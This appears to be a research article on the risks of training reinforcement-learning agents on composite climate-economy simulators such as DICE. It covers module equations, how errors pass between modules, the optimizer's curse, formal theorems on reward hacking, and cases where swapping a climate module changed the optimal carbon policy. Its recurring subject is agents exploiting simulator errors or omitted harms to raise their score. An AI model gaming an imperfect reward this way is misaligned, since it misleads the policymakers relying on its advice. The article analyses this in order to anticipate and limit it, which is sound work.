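# Climate-economy models as a test case for using composite simulators as reward

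## How climate-economy and Earth system models are built, and how one could score an agent

An integrated assessment model (IAM) is a computer model that links the economy, its greenhouse gas emissions, the climate, and the economic damage from warming. Governments use IAMs to put a price on carbon emissions. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses them to compare ways of cutting emissions. An Earth system model (ESM) is a far larger physical simulation that couples the atmosphere, ocean, land, ice and carbon cycle.

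Climate-economy models and Earth system models are both composite simulators. Specialists build the parts, or modules, separately, and the output of one module becomes the input of the next. A quantity that passes between two modules, such as global mean temperature, is called an interface variable.

Software agents can learn to make decisions by practising in a simulator that scores them. For problems that span several sciences, the simulator will often be a composite of modules, and the agent may then gain points from a mistake in one module or in the connection between two. Integrated assessment models (IAMs) are a useful test case for this problem because economists have run optimisers on them since the early 1990s, and critics have documented many of their faults.

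### Once round the loop

The most widely used IAM is DICE, the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy, which William Nordhaus of Yale University first developed around 1990. It treats the world as one region that makes one all-purpose good. *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2024) describes the current version, DICE-2023, which runs in five-year steps. Its working-paper draft (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2023) includes several parameter values that the article leaves to an appendix.

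The economy module takes in the world's capital K (machines, buildings and so on), its labour force L and its productivity A, and computes gross output:

Y(t) = A(t) · K(t)^0.3 · L(t)^0.7

Population and productivity follow fixed paths from outside projections, and nothing that happens in the model alters them. Output then produces emissions:

E(t) = [σ(t) · Y(t) + E_land(t)] · [1 − μ(t)]

Here σ is the carbon dioxide that a unit of output causes when nobody controls emissions, and E_land is the carbon dioxide from land use. The last term contains the emissions control rate μ, the share of emissions that climate policy removes. It is one of two quantities that the optimiser chooses. Control costs a fraction Λ of output:

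Λ(t) = θ(t) · μ(t)^2.6

In 2020 θ is about 11%, so removing all emissions that year would cost 11% of output. The exponent makes the first cuts cheap, so removing half would cost about 1.8%.

The carbon module takes in emissions and hands on M, the mass of carbon in the air. Versions before 2023 did this with three boxes, for the air, the upper ocean and the deep ocean. A pulse of emissions enters the air at once, then drains into the upper ocean over decades and into the deep ocean over centuries, as *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) explains. DICE-2023 has four reservoirs instead, each with its own share ξ of new emissions and its own time constant τ:

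R(t+1) = R(t) + ξ · E(t) − R(t) / [α(t) · τ]

The carbon in the air equals its 1765 level plus the sum of the four reservoirs. The factor α grows as land and ocean fill with carbon and as the planet warms, so more of each new tonne stays in the air. The reservoirs serve to fit a curve and don't correspond to physical stores of carbon, and Barrage and Nordhaus note that a reservoir's content can go negative.

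Carbon in the air changes the planet's energy balance. The extra heating, or radiative forcing, in watts per square metre, is

F(t) = 3.93 · log₂[M(t) / M(1765)] + the forcing from other gases

The temperature module takes in F and spreads its effect over two components, one that responds within a few years and one that takes centuries. Each follows the same rule, with its own lag d and its own strength q:

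T(t+1) = T(t) · e^(−5/d) + q · F(t+1) · [1 − e^(−5/d)]

Their sum is the rise in global mean temperature since 1765. The two strengths add up to 0.764, so a doubling of carbon dioxide, held long enough, warms the planet by 3.93 × 0.764, or 3.0 °C. That one temperature is all that the damage module receives from the climate. The damage function, the formula that turns warming into lost output, is a simple square:

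Ω(t) = 0.003467 · T(t)²

Warming of 3 °C therefore costs 3.1% of output. What remains after damage and the cost of emission control is

Q(t) = [1 − Λ(t)] · [1 − Ω(t)] · Y(t)

People consume part of Q and invest the rest. How much to consume is the optimiser's second choice. Investment adds to the capital stock, which wears out at a rate δ:

K(t+1) = (1 − δ) · K(t) + Q(t) − C(t)

With the new capital stock the loop starts again, in a slightly poorer world if the last period was a hot one. One module remains, and it only keeps score. It takes in consumption per head, c = C/L, and adds up welfare over all periods:

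W = Σ L(t) · [c(t)^(1−φ) / (1 − φ)] · Π(t)

The parameter φ makes an extra dollar count for less when people are richer, and the discount factor Π makes later periods count for less than earlier ones. Both reflect value judgements that strongly affect the results. The standard summary figure from such models is the social cost of carbon, the discounted value of the consumption lost to one extra tonne of carbon dioxide. In DICE-2023, this figure for 2020 is $32 at a constant discount rate of 5% a year and $485 at 1%, with the same climate equations in both runs.

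### Three families of model

DICE is a cost-benefit IAM, a small model that weighs the cost of cutting emissions against the damage avoided. RICE is its regional version. The other two well-known models of this kind are FUND, which Richard Tol began, and PAGE, which originated with Chris Hope at Cambridge. Both are more detailed than DICE in some respects. The National Academies' *Damages Module* (2017), a chapter of a review of the social cost of carbon for the US government, lists 16 regions and 14 kinds of damage for FUND, and eight regions and a chance of abrupt losses above 3 °C for PAGE. But neither has a full loop, because damage in one decade does not slow growth in the next. Weyant (2014) notes in *Integrated assessment of climate change* that PAGE takes output and emissions as outside inputs, and that FUND does the same with its major economic variables. US agencies ran even DICE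 this way when they calculated their official carbon values. They switched off its optimiser and fed it fixed economic scenarios, as Diaz and Moore point out in *Valuing Potential Climate Impacts* (2017).

The second family is detailed energy and land models, or process-based IAMs, of which GCAM and REMIND are two of the best known. They represent power plants, fuels, crops and forests, usually region by region, instead of using one cost curve for all emission cuts. They are mainly used to produce emission scenarios, and the IPCC's 2022 report on cutting emissions drew on a database of more than 3,000 of these. According to the IAM Consortium's *What are IAMs*, few of these models estimate the damage that climate change causes. Those that optimise typically look for the cheapest or highest-welfare way to stay within a carbon budget, so an agent's score in such a model would be the cost of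 reaching a target that someone else had set.

Weyant observes that modellers often fit the cost curves of small cost-benefit IAMs to results from larger, more detailed IAMs. For example, DICE-2023's price for eliminating the last tonne of emissions, $515 in 2050, is a median across the runs of a comparison project called ENGAGE. A cost-benefit IAM is thus composite in two ways, since it consists of several modules and those modules summarise the output of other models.

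The third family is coupled Earth system models, which climate scientists use to project the climate from the physics of moving air and water. They contain no welfare sum, so anyone training an agent in one would first have to add a score, such as the distance from a temperature target.

Speed is a harder obstacle. The IPCC's *AR6 WGIII Annex 3*, the methods annex to the 2022 report, states that running thousands of scenarios through state-of-the-art Earth system models is infeasible. Training an agent can take millions of simulated runs. DICE-2023, by contrast, runs 11 scenarios of 500 years each in 12 seconds on a good desktop computer.

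Emulators, which are fast approximations fitted to the output of slower models, fill the gap. The best known are MAGICC and FaIR. The IPCC used emulators to work out how much warming each of its thousands of scenarios would bring. The carbon module of DICE-2023 is a version of FaIR. *Climate uncertainty impacts on optimal mitigation pathways and social cost of carbon* (2023) describes putting FaIR into an older version of DICE. The researchers ran FaIR on its own from 1750, saved the carbon in each box and the temperatures for 2023, and loaded them into DICE as starting values.

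An emulator is reliable only near the conditions it was fitted to. Weyant reports that the simple climate models used in IAMs match full-scale models well when the climate changes gradually but poorly when it changes abruptly. Barrage and Nordhaus similarly found that their own carbon module closely tracks history and small pulses of emissions but does badly on a pulse of 5,000 billion tonnes of carbon. An agent trained on the emulator would never interact with the ESM, so if its actions pushed the climate outside the fitted range, its score would depend on extrapolation.

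### The welfare sum as a reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from a score. At each step, the agent observes the state of its surroundings and takes an action, and the simulator returns a new state and a number called the reward. Over many runs, the agent adjusts its policy, the rule that picks an action in each state, to raise the total reward it can expect, usually with later rewards discounted. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) compares this with dynamic programming, an older method economists use for the same kind of problem. Dynamic programming requires equations for the reward and for how one state leads to the next. Reinforcement learning needs only samples of what happened after each action, so it suits problems where a simulator is easier to build than a solvable set of equations.

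DICE fits this description with no change to its mathematics. Cai (2025), in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*, writes the 2016 version as a dynamic programme with six state variables and two decisions per period, and each element has a counterpart in reinforcement learning:

| Reinforcement learning | DICE-2016 |
|---|---|
| State | Capital; carbon in the air, upper ocean and deep ocean; temperature of air and ocean; the date |
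| Action | Consumption and the emissions control rate |
| Next state | The equations that carry the six variables forward |
| Reward | The utility of one period's consumption |
| Total score | The discounted sum of utility, W |
| Policy | A rule that sets consumption and control in each state |

(The date belongs in the state because population, productivity and carbon intensity follow fixed timetables.)

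More than thirty years of DICE results are therefore a record of what happens when an optimiser maximises reward in a composite simulator. In the 2024 results, the solver maximises welfare by raising the control rate to 39% in 2050 and 84% in 2100. Warming reaches 2.6 °C by 2100, against 3.6 °C under current climate policies. The present value of consumption on this path is $6,659 trillion, and a path that holds warming below 2 °C gives $6,647 trillion, less than 0.2% lower. Barrage and Nordhaus remark that the hill of wealth is flat at the top. With a flat top, a small error in any module could lead an optimiser that selects only for the highest value to a very different climate policy.

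Another of Barrage and Nordhaus's runs shows why a person has to check the results. To hold warming to 1.5 °C, emissions would have to fall almost to zero within five years. In DICE, that takes either a drop in economic output of around 75% or cuts faster than the modellers find believable. The run still produces a social cost of carbon of $3,557 a tonne for 2020. They present the figure as a sign of how catastrophic the loss of output would be, and advise readers to treat the scenario as infeasible. They also limit every run. The control rate may rise by no more than 12 percentage points in five years, it may not exceed 100% before 2120, and reflecting sunlight back into space is not an option. Anyone who turned DICE into a training environment would have to decide which of these limits to keep, since each one excludes a region where the modellers do not trust the equations.

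The comparison between solver and agent is limited because a conventional solver has the full equations and few controls to set. *Scenario-based actuarial climate risk assessment via calibration of the DICE model* (2025) describes the original method as brute-force maximisation over consumption and control in each of about 100 periods, or about 200 numbers. The solver also has perfect foresight, so it sets today's control rate knowing all future costs and damages. An agent starts without the equations or this foresight and has to find good actions by trial and error. Rawat reports that where exact dynamic programming is possible, it generally matches or beats the sampled methods, which can settle on a poor policy without any sign of it. In a model as small as DICE, a trained agent might therefore well miss an error that a solver finds.

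In a larger model, a learning agent could instead have the advantage over a solver. It may control many variables at once, such as the savings, emission cuts and tariffs of every region in RICE-N, a simulator for training negotiating agents, and so can reach combinations that a solver with two controls never tries. The solver's foresight may also matter less than it seems, since an agent that replays the same fixed century thousands of times learns to act as if it knew the future. These are inferences from how the two methods work. The solver results show which errors can be found, but not how often a learning agent would find them.

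Most modellers would object that they never meant their models to be used this way. The IPCC's *AR6 WGIII Chapter 03* states that "scenarios are not predictions or forecasts". The IAM Consortium, the modellers' own association, describes the aim as policy-relevant insight. Weyant, who thinks the cost-benefit models have taught policymakers a good deal, concedes that specific numbers are hard to defend. The optimal carbon prices he lists for 2015 are $10 a tonne in FUND, $18 in DICE and $71 in PAGE. A reader can compare the three models to learn which assumptions drive the price, but an agent would be trained on one of them and adopt its price.

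A model must meet a stricter standard to serve as a reward than to provide insight. A model can help people understand the trade-off between consumption now and later even if its numbers are off, and Barrage and Nordhaus defend the simplicity of DICE on that ground. A reward has to rank policies correctly, including policies that no modeller would have thought to run. In the 2023 draft, Barrage and Nordhaus put what they call a "warning label" on the damage function, which they calibrated for warming of 1 to 4 °C and do not recommend beyond that. Economists who read the paper can heed the label, but an agent at 6 °C would receive a damage figure of 12.5% of output with no warning.

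## When an error in a simulator changes what an agent learns

Every simulator has errors, but many don't affect what an agent learns. An error matters when it changes which policy scores highest. A few lines of algebra show when that happens and how much worse the agent's policy can be as a result.

### A limit on the loss

Let J(π) be the score that a policy π would deserve in reality, and Ĵ(π) the score that the simulator gives it. The difference between them is the reward error, e(π):

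Ĵ(π) = J(π) + e(π)

Let π* be the truly best policy and π̂ the policy with the highest simulated score, which is what perfect training in the simulator would produce. Then

Ĵ(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π*)

J(π̂) + e(π̂) ≥ J(π*) + e(π*)

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ e(π̂) − e(π*)

The left-hand side of the last line is the agent's regret in the real world, or how much worse its policy does than the best one. It is at most the error on the chosen policy minus the error on the best policy, so an error that is equal for all policies cancels out. For example, a model that overstated welfare by a trillion dollars under every policy would still lead to the right choice.

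Suppose an agent chooses between two policies with true scores of 10 and 6, and the simulator scores the first correctly but the second 5 too high. The simulated scores are 10 and 11, so the agent picks the second policy and loses 4, which is within the limit of 5. If the error were 3, the second policy would score 9 and the agent would lose nothing. The agent also loses 4 if the simulator scores the second policy correctly but the first 5 too low. In a climate-economy model, overstating the cost of emission cuts can therefore mislead an agent just as much as understating the damage from warming.

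The largest error in a simulator does not always change what an agent learns. A third policy with a true score of 1 and an error of 8 would score 9, and the agent would still pass it over because another policy scores higher. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes this point about reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score through behaviour its designers didn't want. The paper calls e the signed proxy gap and notes that maximising the score does not generally maximise the gap. Ranking a simulator's faults by size may therefore put the wrong ones first.

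In DICE, scores are nearly flat around the best path, which is worth only $12 trillion more than the one that stays below 2 °C. A larger error in favour of the cooler path would reverse their order. But if the errors on the two paths differ by only slightly more than $12 trillion, the limit implies that the regret is small too. The flat top therefore makes the choice sensitive to error but keeps the loss small, provided that the true scores are as flat as the simulated ones. If real damage rises much faster at high temperatures than the model assumes, the errors on hot and cool paths differ greatly and the loss can be large.

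### Why searching finds errors

A trained agent compares far more than two policies, and taking the highest of many scores favours policies with lucky errors. Suppose that all candidates are equally good, and that the simulator gives each an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. Each score is then right on average, but the highest score is too high:

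| Candidates compared | Expected error on the one with the highest score |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85σ |
| 100 | 2.5σ |
| 10,000 | 3.9σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9σ |

Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse, a term from Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). The row for three candidates is their worked example, which the Effective Altruism Forum's page *Optimizer's curse* quotes. In a correction to their simulations, Smith and Winkler (2007) report that the expected disappointment shrinks as the options' true values get further apart.

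Disappointment is not the same as regret. If all candidates are equally good, the agent loses nothing by choosing the luckiest, and its designers merely expect too much of it. Regret appears when the candidates differ. Suppose that the true scores are also normally distributed, with a standard deviation of τ, and are independent of the errors. On average, the real share of the winner's lead over the field is

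τ² / (τ² + σ²)

When true scores vary as much as errors do (τ = σ), half of the simulated lead is real. Of a million candidates, the one with the highest simulated score has a simulated lead of 6.9σ and a true lead of 3.4σ. The truly best candidate leads by 4.9σ, so the regret is about 1.4σ. If true scores vary three times as much as errors do, 90% of the lead is real and the regret falls to about 0.7σ. The spread of the errors therefore has to be judged against the spread of the true scores.

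The standard remedy is to pull each estimate towards the average, and to pull less reliable estimates further. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler did this with hierarchical Bayesian analysis. If all estimates are equally unreliable, the correction lowers the estimate for the top-scoring policy but doesn't change the ranking. It changes the agent's choice only if someone knows which policies the simulator scores least reliably, such as those that take the climate far outside the range the modellers checked.

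The table is only a rough guide to a real simulator. Similar policies have similar errors, so a million training runs are equivalent to far fewer than a million independent draws. In a deterministic model such as DICE, a policy also gets the same error every time, so repeating the run doesn't average it away. On the other hand, errors far from the conditions used for tuning can be much larger than a normal distribution with a single σ implies. The agent may be drawn to those conditions because the scores are most wrong there.

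### How errors pass from module to module

In a composite simulator, an error usually starts in one module and reaches the score through others. The damage function that Barrage and Nordhaus use, 0.003467 · T², is simple enough to show what happens on the way. Suppose that the temperature module always gives a figure 0.5 °C too low:

| True warming | Damage at the true temperature | Damage in the model | Hidden damage |
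|---|---|---|---|
| 3 °C | 3.12% of output | 2.17% | 0.95% |
| 6 °C | 12.48% of output | 10.49% | 1.99% |

The temperature error is identical in both rows, yet the error in the score doubles. A constant error in an interface variable therefore favours hotter paths instead of cancelling out when paths are compared. Going from 3 °C to 6 °C costs 9.4% of output in reality but 8.3% in the model. An agent that could avoid those three degrees for 9% of output should do so, but the model would make it decline and lose about 0.4% of output. The most an agent can lose from this error when choosing between the two worlds is the difference between the hidden amounts, about 1% of output.

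If the error were proportional, with the temperature always 10% too low, the model would understate losses by 0.6% of output at 3 °C and 2.4% at 6 °C, a fourfold increase instead of a twofold one.

An error can change form several times before it reaches the score. Suppose the carbon module understates atmospheric carbon by 5%. Radiative forcing depends on the logarithm of that quantity, so the forcing is too low by 0.29 watts per square metre whatever the carbon level. Once the climate has adjusted, the temperature is 0.22 °C too low. The damage function then turns this constant shortfall into an error that grows with warming, understating damage by 0.4% of output at 3 °C and 0.9% at 6 °C.

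Multiplying a small error by the slope of each later module gives its approximate effect on the simulator's result. The slope of the damage function is 2.1% of economic output per degree at 3 °C of warming and 4.2% at 6 °C, so the same temperature error changes damages twice as much at 6 °C. People who build a temperature module normally judge it in degrees, so the two rows of the table look equally good until someone connects the damage module.

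In DICE, the error then feeds back through the model. Hidden damage leaves too much output, and some of the excess becomes capital, which raises output and emissions in the next period. Errors in two modules can also offset each other for a while.

### Formal results on reward hacking

Theorists have tried to say in general when it is safe to optimise an imperfect score. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls two reward functions hackable if they rank at least one pair of policies in opposite order. Its example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each truly worth 1. A reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom never reverses the true order, although it sometimes gives equal scores to outcomes of different true value. A reward that counts only the attic ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms,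 even though cleaning those two is worth more.

Their main theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions. It applies to any set of policies that includes all the small variations on some policy, such as slightly higher or lower chances of taking each action. On such a set, two reward functions are always hackable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. This is because a policy's total score is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. If two rewards have truly different weights, their scores rise in different directions, so some small change to the policy raises one and lowers the other. Restricting the set to policies that already score well doesn't help, because those also have small variations. If the set of policies is finite, however, a useful reward that never reverses the true order exists.

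This theorem changes the reward and keeps the world's behaviour fixed. In a climate-economy model, many errors are in the behaviour itself, for example in how carbon leads to warming. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to that case. On the same large sets of policies, two models of how the world responds to actions will again rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, except in the trivial cases. For finite lists of policies, the conditions that guarantee a safe reward don't guarantee a safe world model.

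These theorems alone are little help in deciding which simulators to worry about, because they apply to nearly all of them. A reversal counts even if the two policies differ by a millionth of a point or no agent would ever encounter them. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict and stress that a hackable reward is far from certain to lead to hacking. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that one can't tell from hackability whether the resulting policy is good, bad or disastrous.

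Bhamidipaty and colleagues therefore also looked for a limit on the size of a reversal. With rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that two models can't both disagree about a pair of policies by more than ε if

1/(1 − γ) < √(ε/δ)

Here γ is the discount factor per step, and 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of future steps that matter to the agent. The distance δ is the largest difference between the two models' probabilities for what happens next. With 10 steps, the largest possible reversal is about 100δ, and with 100 steps it is about 10,000δ. So an agent that plans far ahead needs a much more accurate model than one that plans a few steps ahead.

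For a model like DICE, this guarantee rules out almost nothing. The theorem covers only models with finitely many states, so someone would first have to put DICE on a grid. DICE is also deterministic. If two deterministic models predict different next states, δ takes its maximum value of 1, whether the predictions differ by half a degree or by ten. The 2023 draft of DICE discounts welfare at 1% a year, which gives an effective horizon of about 21 five-year steps. On a scale with a maximum of 20.6, the exact form of the theorem rules out only reversals larger than 19.6. Following an error through the modules, as in the temperature example, gives a far more useful figure.

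*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines what happens when a reward omits things people care about. In its model, people care about several attributes of the world, but the reward includes only some of them, and resources are limited. An agent can then always raise its score by giving up a little of an omitted attribute to gain a little of a rewarded one. If this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. True welfare falls below any given level if pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to something impossible or undesirable, and if at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

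DICE has omissions of this kind. According to Barrage and Nordhaus, the studies behind its damage function generally leave out biodiversity loss, ocean acidification, extreme events and social unrest. They add 0.5% of output at 3 °C as an allowance for these and other gaps. The allowance depends on temperature, so it covers a missing harm only as long as that harm changes with temperature. Ocean acidification depends on carbon dioxide instead. An agent that could reflect sunlight back into space could cool the planet while continuing to emit, and the resulting acidification would not lower its score. DICE excludes that action and limits the control rate, so the theorem's unlimited loss doesn't apply, but an agent would still have an incentive to neglect harms that its score omits.

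*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as ordinary human driving in a traffic simulator. The definition requires only that the simulated and true rewards be correlated, with coefficient r, in the situations that arise under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when an agent trained on the simulated reward gets a lower true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. It is also closer to what a government would want to know, which is whether the agent's advice is worse than carrying on as before.

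With this definition, Laidlaw and colleagues can put a floor under the true result. Let G be the agent's true gain over the base policy and Ĝ its simulated gain, both in standard deviations of the respective reward under the base policy. Then

G ≥ [Ĝ − √((1 − r²) · χ²)] / r

The quantity χ² measures how far the agent has moved from the situations the base policy encounters. If the agent keeps to situations that make up half of the base policy's time, in the same proportions, χ² is 1. If it keeps to a tenth, χ² is 9. With a correlation of 0.9 and a simulated gain of one standard deviation, the true gain is at least 0.63 in the first case. In the second, the lower bound is −0.34, so the agent may have made things worse.

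In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) tightened the lower bound by calculating the worst true reward consistent with the correlation. Their formula raises the first figure to 0.90 and leaves the second at about −0.33. A high correlation therefore protects an agent that stays near familiar conditions, but gives little protection to one that specialises.

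Both guarantees no longer hold if the agent enters a situation that the base policy never reaches. Liu and colleagues note that the true reward there could be arbitrarily bad. For a climate model, the natural base policy is what governments have done so far, because the observations were made under those policies. Those policies have never led to 6 °C of warming or a complete halt to emissions within five years, so the guarantees don't cover an agent that causes either.

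Whether an agent tries such things depends partly on where it starts. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) is a study of policy gradient training, a common method that gradually makes rewarded outputs more likely. The researchers proved that reward errors on outputs that are very unlikely at the start barely affect what the system learns. Some errors even help, such as scoring a mediocre output too low, which makes training less likely to get stuck on it.

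Their proof is for a simplified language model with a single input. For the protection to hold, the outputs must be exponentially rarer at the start the longer training lasts. The protection may never apply in a climate simulator, because an agent that begins with random control rates will visit some very hot worlds in its first runs.

### Four questions to ask of each failure

The theory suggests four questions about any documented fault in a simulator. They are inferred from the results above, and none of these papers proposes them as a test. If the answer to any of the first three is no, the fault should do little harm to a trained agent's performance. The fourth is whether people would find the fault before training starts.

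1. Can the agent's actions reach the error? In DICE, no action changes the population projections. A wrong projection can still matter, because it alters how much future damage counts, but the agent can't make the mistake any bigger. It can reach an error at 6 °C simply by leaving emissions alone.

2. Does the error favour a worse policy? This depends on the sign of the error and on how it varies between policies. A temperature that is too low favours emitting too much, and one that is too high favours cutting too fast. An error that adds to the score of the policy that was already best does no harm.

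3. Is the gain from the error large beside honest gains? In the two-policy example, an error of 3 changed nothing and an error of 5 cost the agent 4, because the true gap was 4. On the flat top of DICE, even a small error can decide the choice, though the regret is then usually small as well.

4. Would ordinary validation miss it? Modellers mostly compare their output with past observations and with other models. Thermometer records would expose a temperature that was already half a degree too low today. They can't expose an error that begins at 4 °C, and a comparison with other models won't either if those models share the same assumption.

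## Optimal policies that changed when one module was replaced

Researchers can isolate the effect of one module by replacing it, keeping the rest of the model fixed and optimising again. Economists have done this with DICE's climate module and with its formula for the cost of emission cuts, and both replacements changed the best policy considerably. In a related dispute over a smaller model, most of a policy's appeal came from the module that critics replaced.

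### A climate module that warms too slowly

After a pulse of carbon dioxide enters the atmosphere, land and oceans slowly absorb part of it, which weakens the heating. Meanwhile, the planet slowly keeps warming towards the temperature that the remaining gas would eventually cause. In full-scale climate models, these two effects roughly cancel after about a decade, so the temperature rises quickly and then stays nearly level.

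In *Are economists getting climate dynamics right and does it matter?* (2020), Dietz, van der Ploeg and colleagues simulated the same pulse of carbon dioxide in 256 combinations of climate-science models and in the climate modules of six economic models, including DICE, FUND and PAGE. Almost all the economic models' modules produced warming much too slowly. The exception was a 2014 model by Golosov and colleagues, who assumed that emissions cause warming without delay.

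Most of the economic modules also wrongly show land and oceans absorbing more carbon each year as carbon dioxide builds up in the air. The climate-science models suggest that absorption falls, because warm water that already holds a lot of carbon takes up less. Of the economic models, only FUND had this feedback.

The researchers then kept the economy of DICE-2016 and connected it to each of five climate modules. Optimal warming in 2100 ranged from 2 °C to 4 °C, depending only on the module. Because those modules differ in several ways, the researchers also built two artificial ones that differ from a benchmark only in speed. These reach the same long-run warming as the benchmark after a pulse, but with delays of 56 and 112 years. Those delays are five and ten times the benchmark's, which implies a benchmark delay of about 11 years.

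The table gives the optimal policy for each module. Prices are in 2010 dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide, and emissions are in billions of tonnes a year.

| Climate module | Price in 2020 | Price in 2100 | Emissions in 2100 | Simulated warming in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark with carbon-cycle feedbacks | $30 | $242 | 17.8 | 2.95 °C |
| Benchmark without feedbacks | $27 | $198 | 25.3 | 3.01 °C |
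| No feedbacks, 56-year delay | $23 | $159 | 32.4 | 2.93 °C |
| No feedbacks, 112-year delay | $18 | $123 | 39.7 | 2.67 °C |

Leaving out the feedbacks raises optimal emissions in 2100 by 42%. Adding the 112-year delay raises them by another 57% and cuts the 2020 price by a third. The delay also makes the discount rate matter more, because it moves damage further into the future. Switching to a lower discount rate raises the 2020 price by 50% in the benchmark without feedbacks and by 68% with the longest delay.

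In the last column, the policy with the highest emissions has the lowest warming in 2100, because most of its warming comes later. These figures would mislead anyone who checked an agent's policy by its simulated results.

A rough calculation from the table suggests how much this policy would cost if the benchmark without feedbacks were the real world. In 2100 it leaves 14.4 billion tonnes of emissions that would cost between $123 and $198 a tonne to prevent, while each tonne does about $198 of damage. The average loss is therefore about $37 a tonne, or $540 billion for the year, roughly 0.1% of world output in DICE by then. The true loss would be higher because extra emissions in earlier decades would make each tonne more harmful, and a steeper damage function would raise it further. Even so, the large change in policy causes only a small loss, as expected given that welfare in DICE changes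 little near its optimum.

The climate module of DICE-2016 warmed too slowly at first and also became too hot later. Nordhaus had concluded from it that the world could no longer stay below 2 °C. When Dietz and colleagues forced the model to meet that limit, the carbon price in 2020 was $143 and emissions fell below zero by 2050. With the benchmark module, the price was $48 and emissions in 2050 were still 24 billion tonnes. An agent trained on the faulty module to stay below 2 °C would probably cut emissions much too fast. A module whose only fault was a delay would instead lead a welfare-maximising agent to cut them too slowly, so the direction of the harm depends on both the reward and the error.

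Of the theory's four questions, the one about validation has the most worrying answer here. Comparing economic models with one another would not have exposed the delay, because nearly all of them had it. An agent also reaches the error whenever it changes emissions, and a delay alone favours emitting too much. Dietz and colleagues note that economists and climate scientists developed their models in parallel, which allowed the two sets to diverge. They also say that climate dynamics don't matter more than everything else, since damage and discounting matter too, but that the faults in modelling them are easy to fix.

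Folini and colleagues made such a repair in CDICE, a recalibrated version of the DICE climate module. As *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* explains, they fitted the carbon cycle to a pulse of 100 billion tonnes of carbon and the temperature equations to a sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide. They then checked the result on cases they had not used for fitting, such as a rise in carbon dioxide of 1% a year.

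The FaIR-based carbon module of DICE-2023 includes the missing feedback. Barrage and Nordhaus report that the new model has a much lower optimal temperature than its predecessor, a cheaper path to 2 °C and a much higher social cost of carbon. They revised discounting and other components in the same update, so these changes can't be attributed to the carbon module alone.

*Advancing the estimation of future climate impacts within the United States* uses 2,237 calibrated parameter sets for FaIR, selected from a million candidates. These sets cover much of the known uncertainty, but FaIR can represent only feedbacks and tipping points that already appear in larger models or in past observations. A reward computed with FaIR would therefore not penalize an agent for pushing the climate past an unknown tipping point.

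### A policy that relied on the delay

In *Steering the Climate System* (2017), Derek Lemoine and Ivan Rudik found that the cheapest way to keep warming below a chosen limit is to use the climate's inertia, delaying emission cuts and emitting more in total than under the Hotelling rule, economists' usual answer. Under that rule, the carbon price rises at the rate of interest. Lemoine and Rudik's carbon price rises more slowly, peaks and then falls.

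A simplified version of the problem shows why. Let g(s) be the warming that one tonne of carbon dioxide causes s years after its emission, and suppose that the temperature limit matters at a single date, τ. On the cheapest path, a dollar of present value spent on the last cut must buy the same reduction in warming at τ, whenever the cut takes place. The carbon price P is then

P(t) = λ · e^(rt) · g(τ − t)

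where r is the interest rate and λ depends on how strict the limit is. If g is constant, a tonne does the same harm at τ whether someone emits it early or late, and the price rises at exactly the rate r. This is the Hotelling rule. If warming takes a long time to develop, tonnes emitted shortly before τ hardly matter at τ, and the price falls as that date approaches. (Lemoine and Rudik's limit also applies after it is first reached, which complicates the formula.)

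The climate module determines g. In Lemoine and Rudik's version, carbon in the air above its natural level, M, decays at a single rate k, and temperature moves towards its final value at a single rate h:

dM/dt = E − k · M

dT/dt = h · [T_final(M) − T]

If warming is proportional to the added carbon, these equations give

g(s) ∝ [e^(−ks) − e^(−hs)] / (h − k)

If, for example, both rates are close to 1% a year, the warming from a tonne peaks a century after its emission and reaches only 27% of that peak after 11 years. By the time the planet has responded, much of the gas has left the air. The optimiser can therefore let carbon dioxide rise temporarily above the level that would eventually break the temperature limit. The working-paper version of *Steering the Climate System* (Rudik, 2015) describes this overshoot. Under the first equation, some emissions can even continue forever, since carbon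 decay can offset them.

In *Steering the Climate System*, a published comment on the article, Mattauch, Matthews and colleagues (2020) replied that warming does not lag substantially behind emissions. With a climate module that matches the range of complex Earth system models, the cheapest path to 2 °C has a carbon price that starts high and rises at the interest rate. An extended version of the comment states that the 2017 policy keeps the price near zero until 2075. It traces the disagreement to two different lags. Temperature lags well behind the concentration of carbon dioxide, but not behind emissions, because the concentration falls while the temperature catches up.

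Their replacement module changes both equations. Mattauch and colleagues explain in an appendix that a single decay rate can't describe the carbon cycle, because a significant part of each tonne emitted stays in the air for many thousands of years. They divide emissions among four pools with different decay rates, one of them zero, and fit the result to 16 detailed carbon-cycle models. They model temperature with a surface layer that warms quickly and a deep ocean that warms slowly, fitted to 16 climate models. The permanent pool removes the allowance for emitting forever, and the quick surface response removes most of the delay between emissions and warming.

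In their 2020 reply, *Steering the Climate System*, Lemoine and Rudik pointed out that the 2017 article had already tested a more realistic carbon model, which produced a tax path very similar to the critics'. They also found that the simplifications in their temperature equation did not qualitatively change their conclusions. Accounting for inertia still cut the initial tax by 42% and the present value of abatement costs by 39%.

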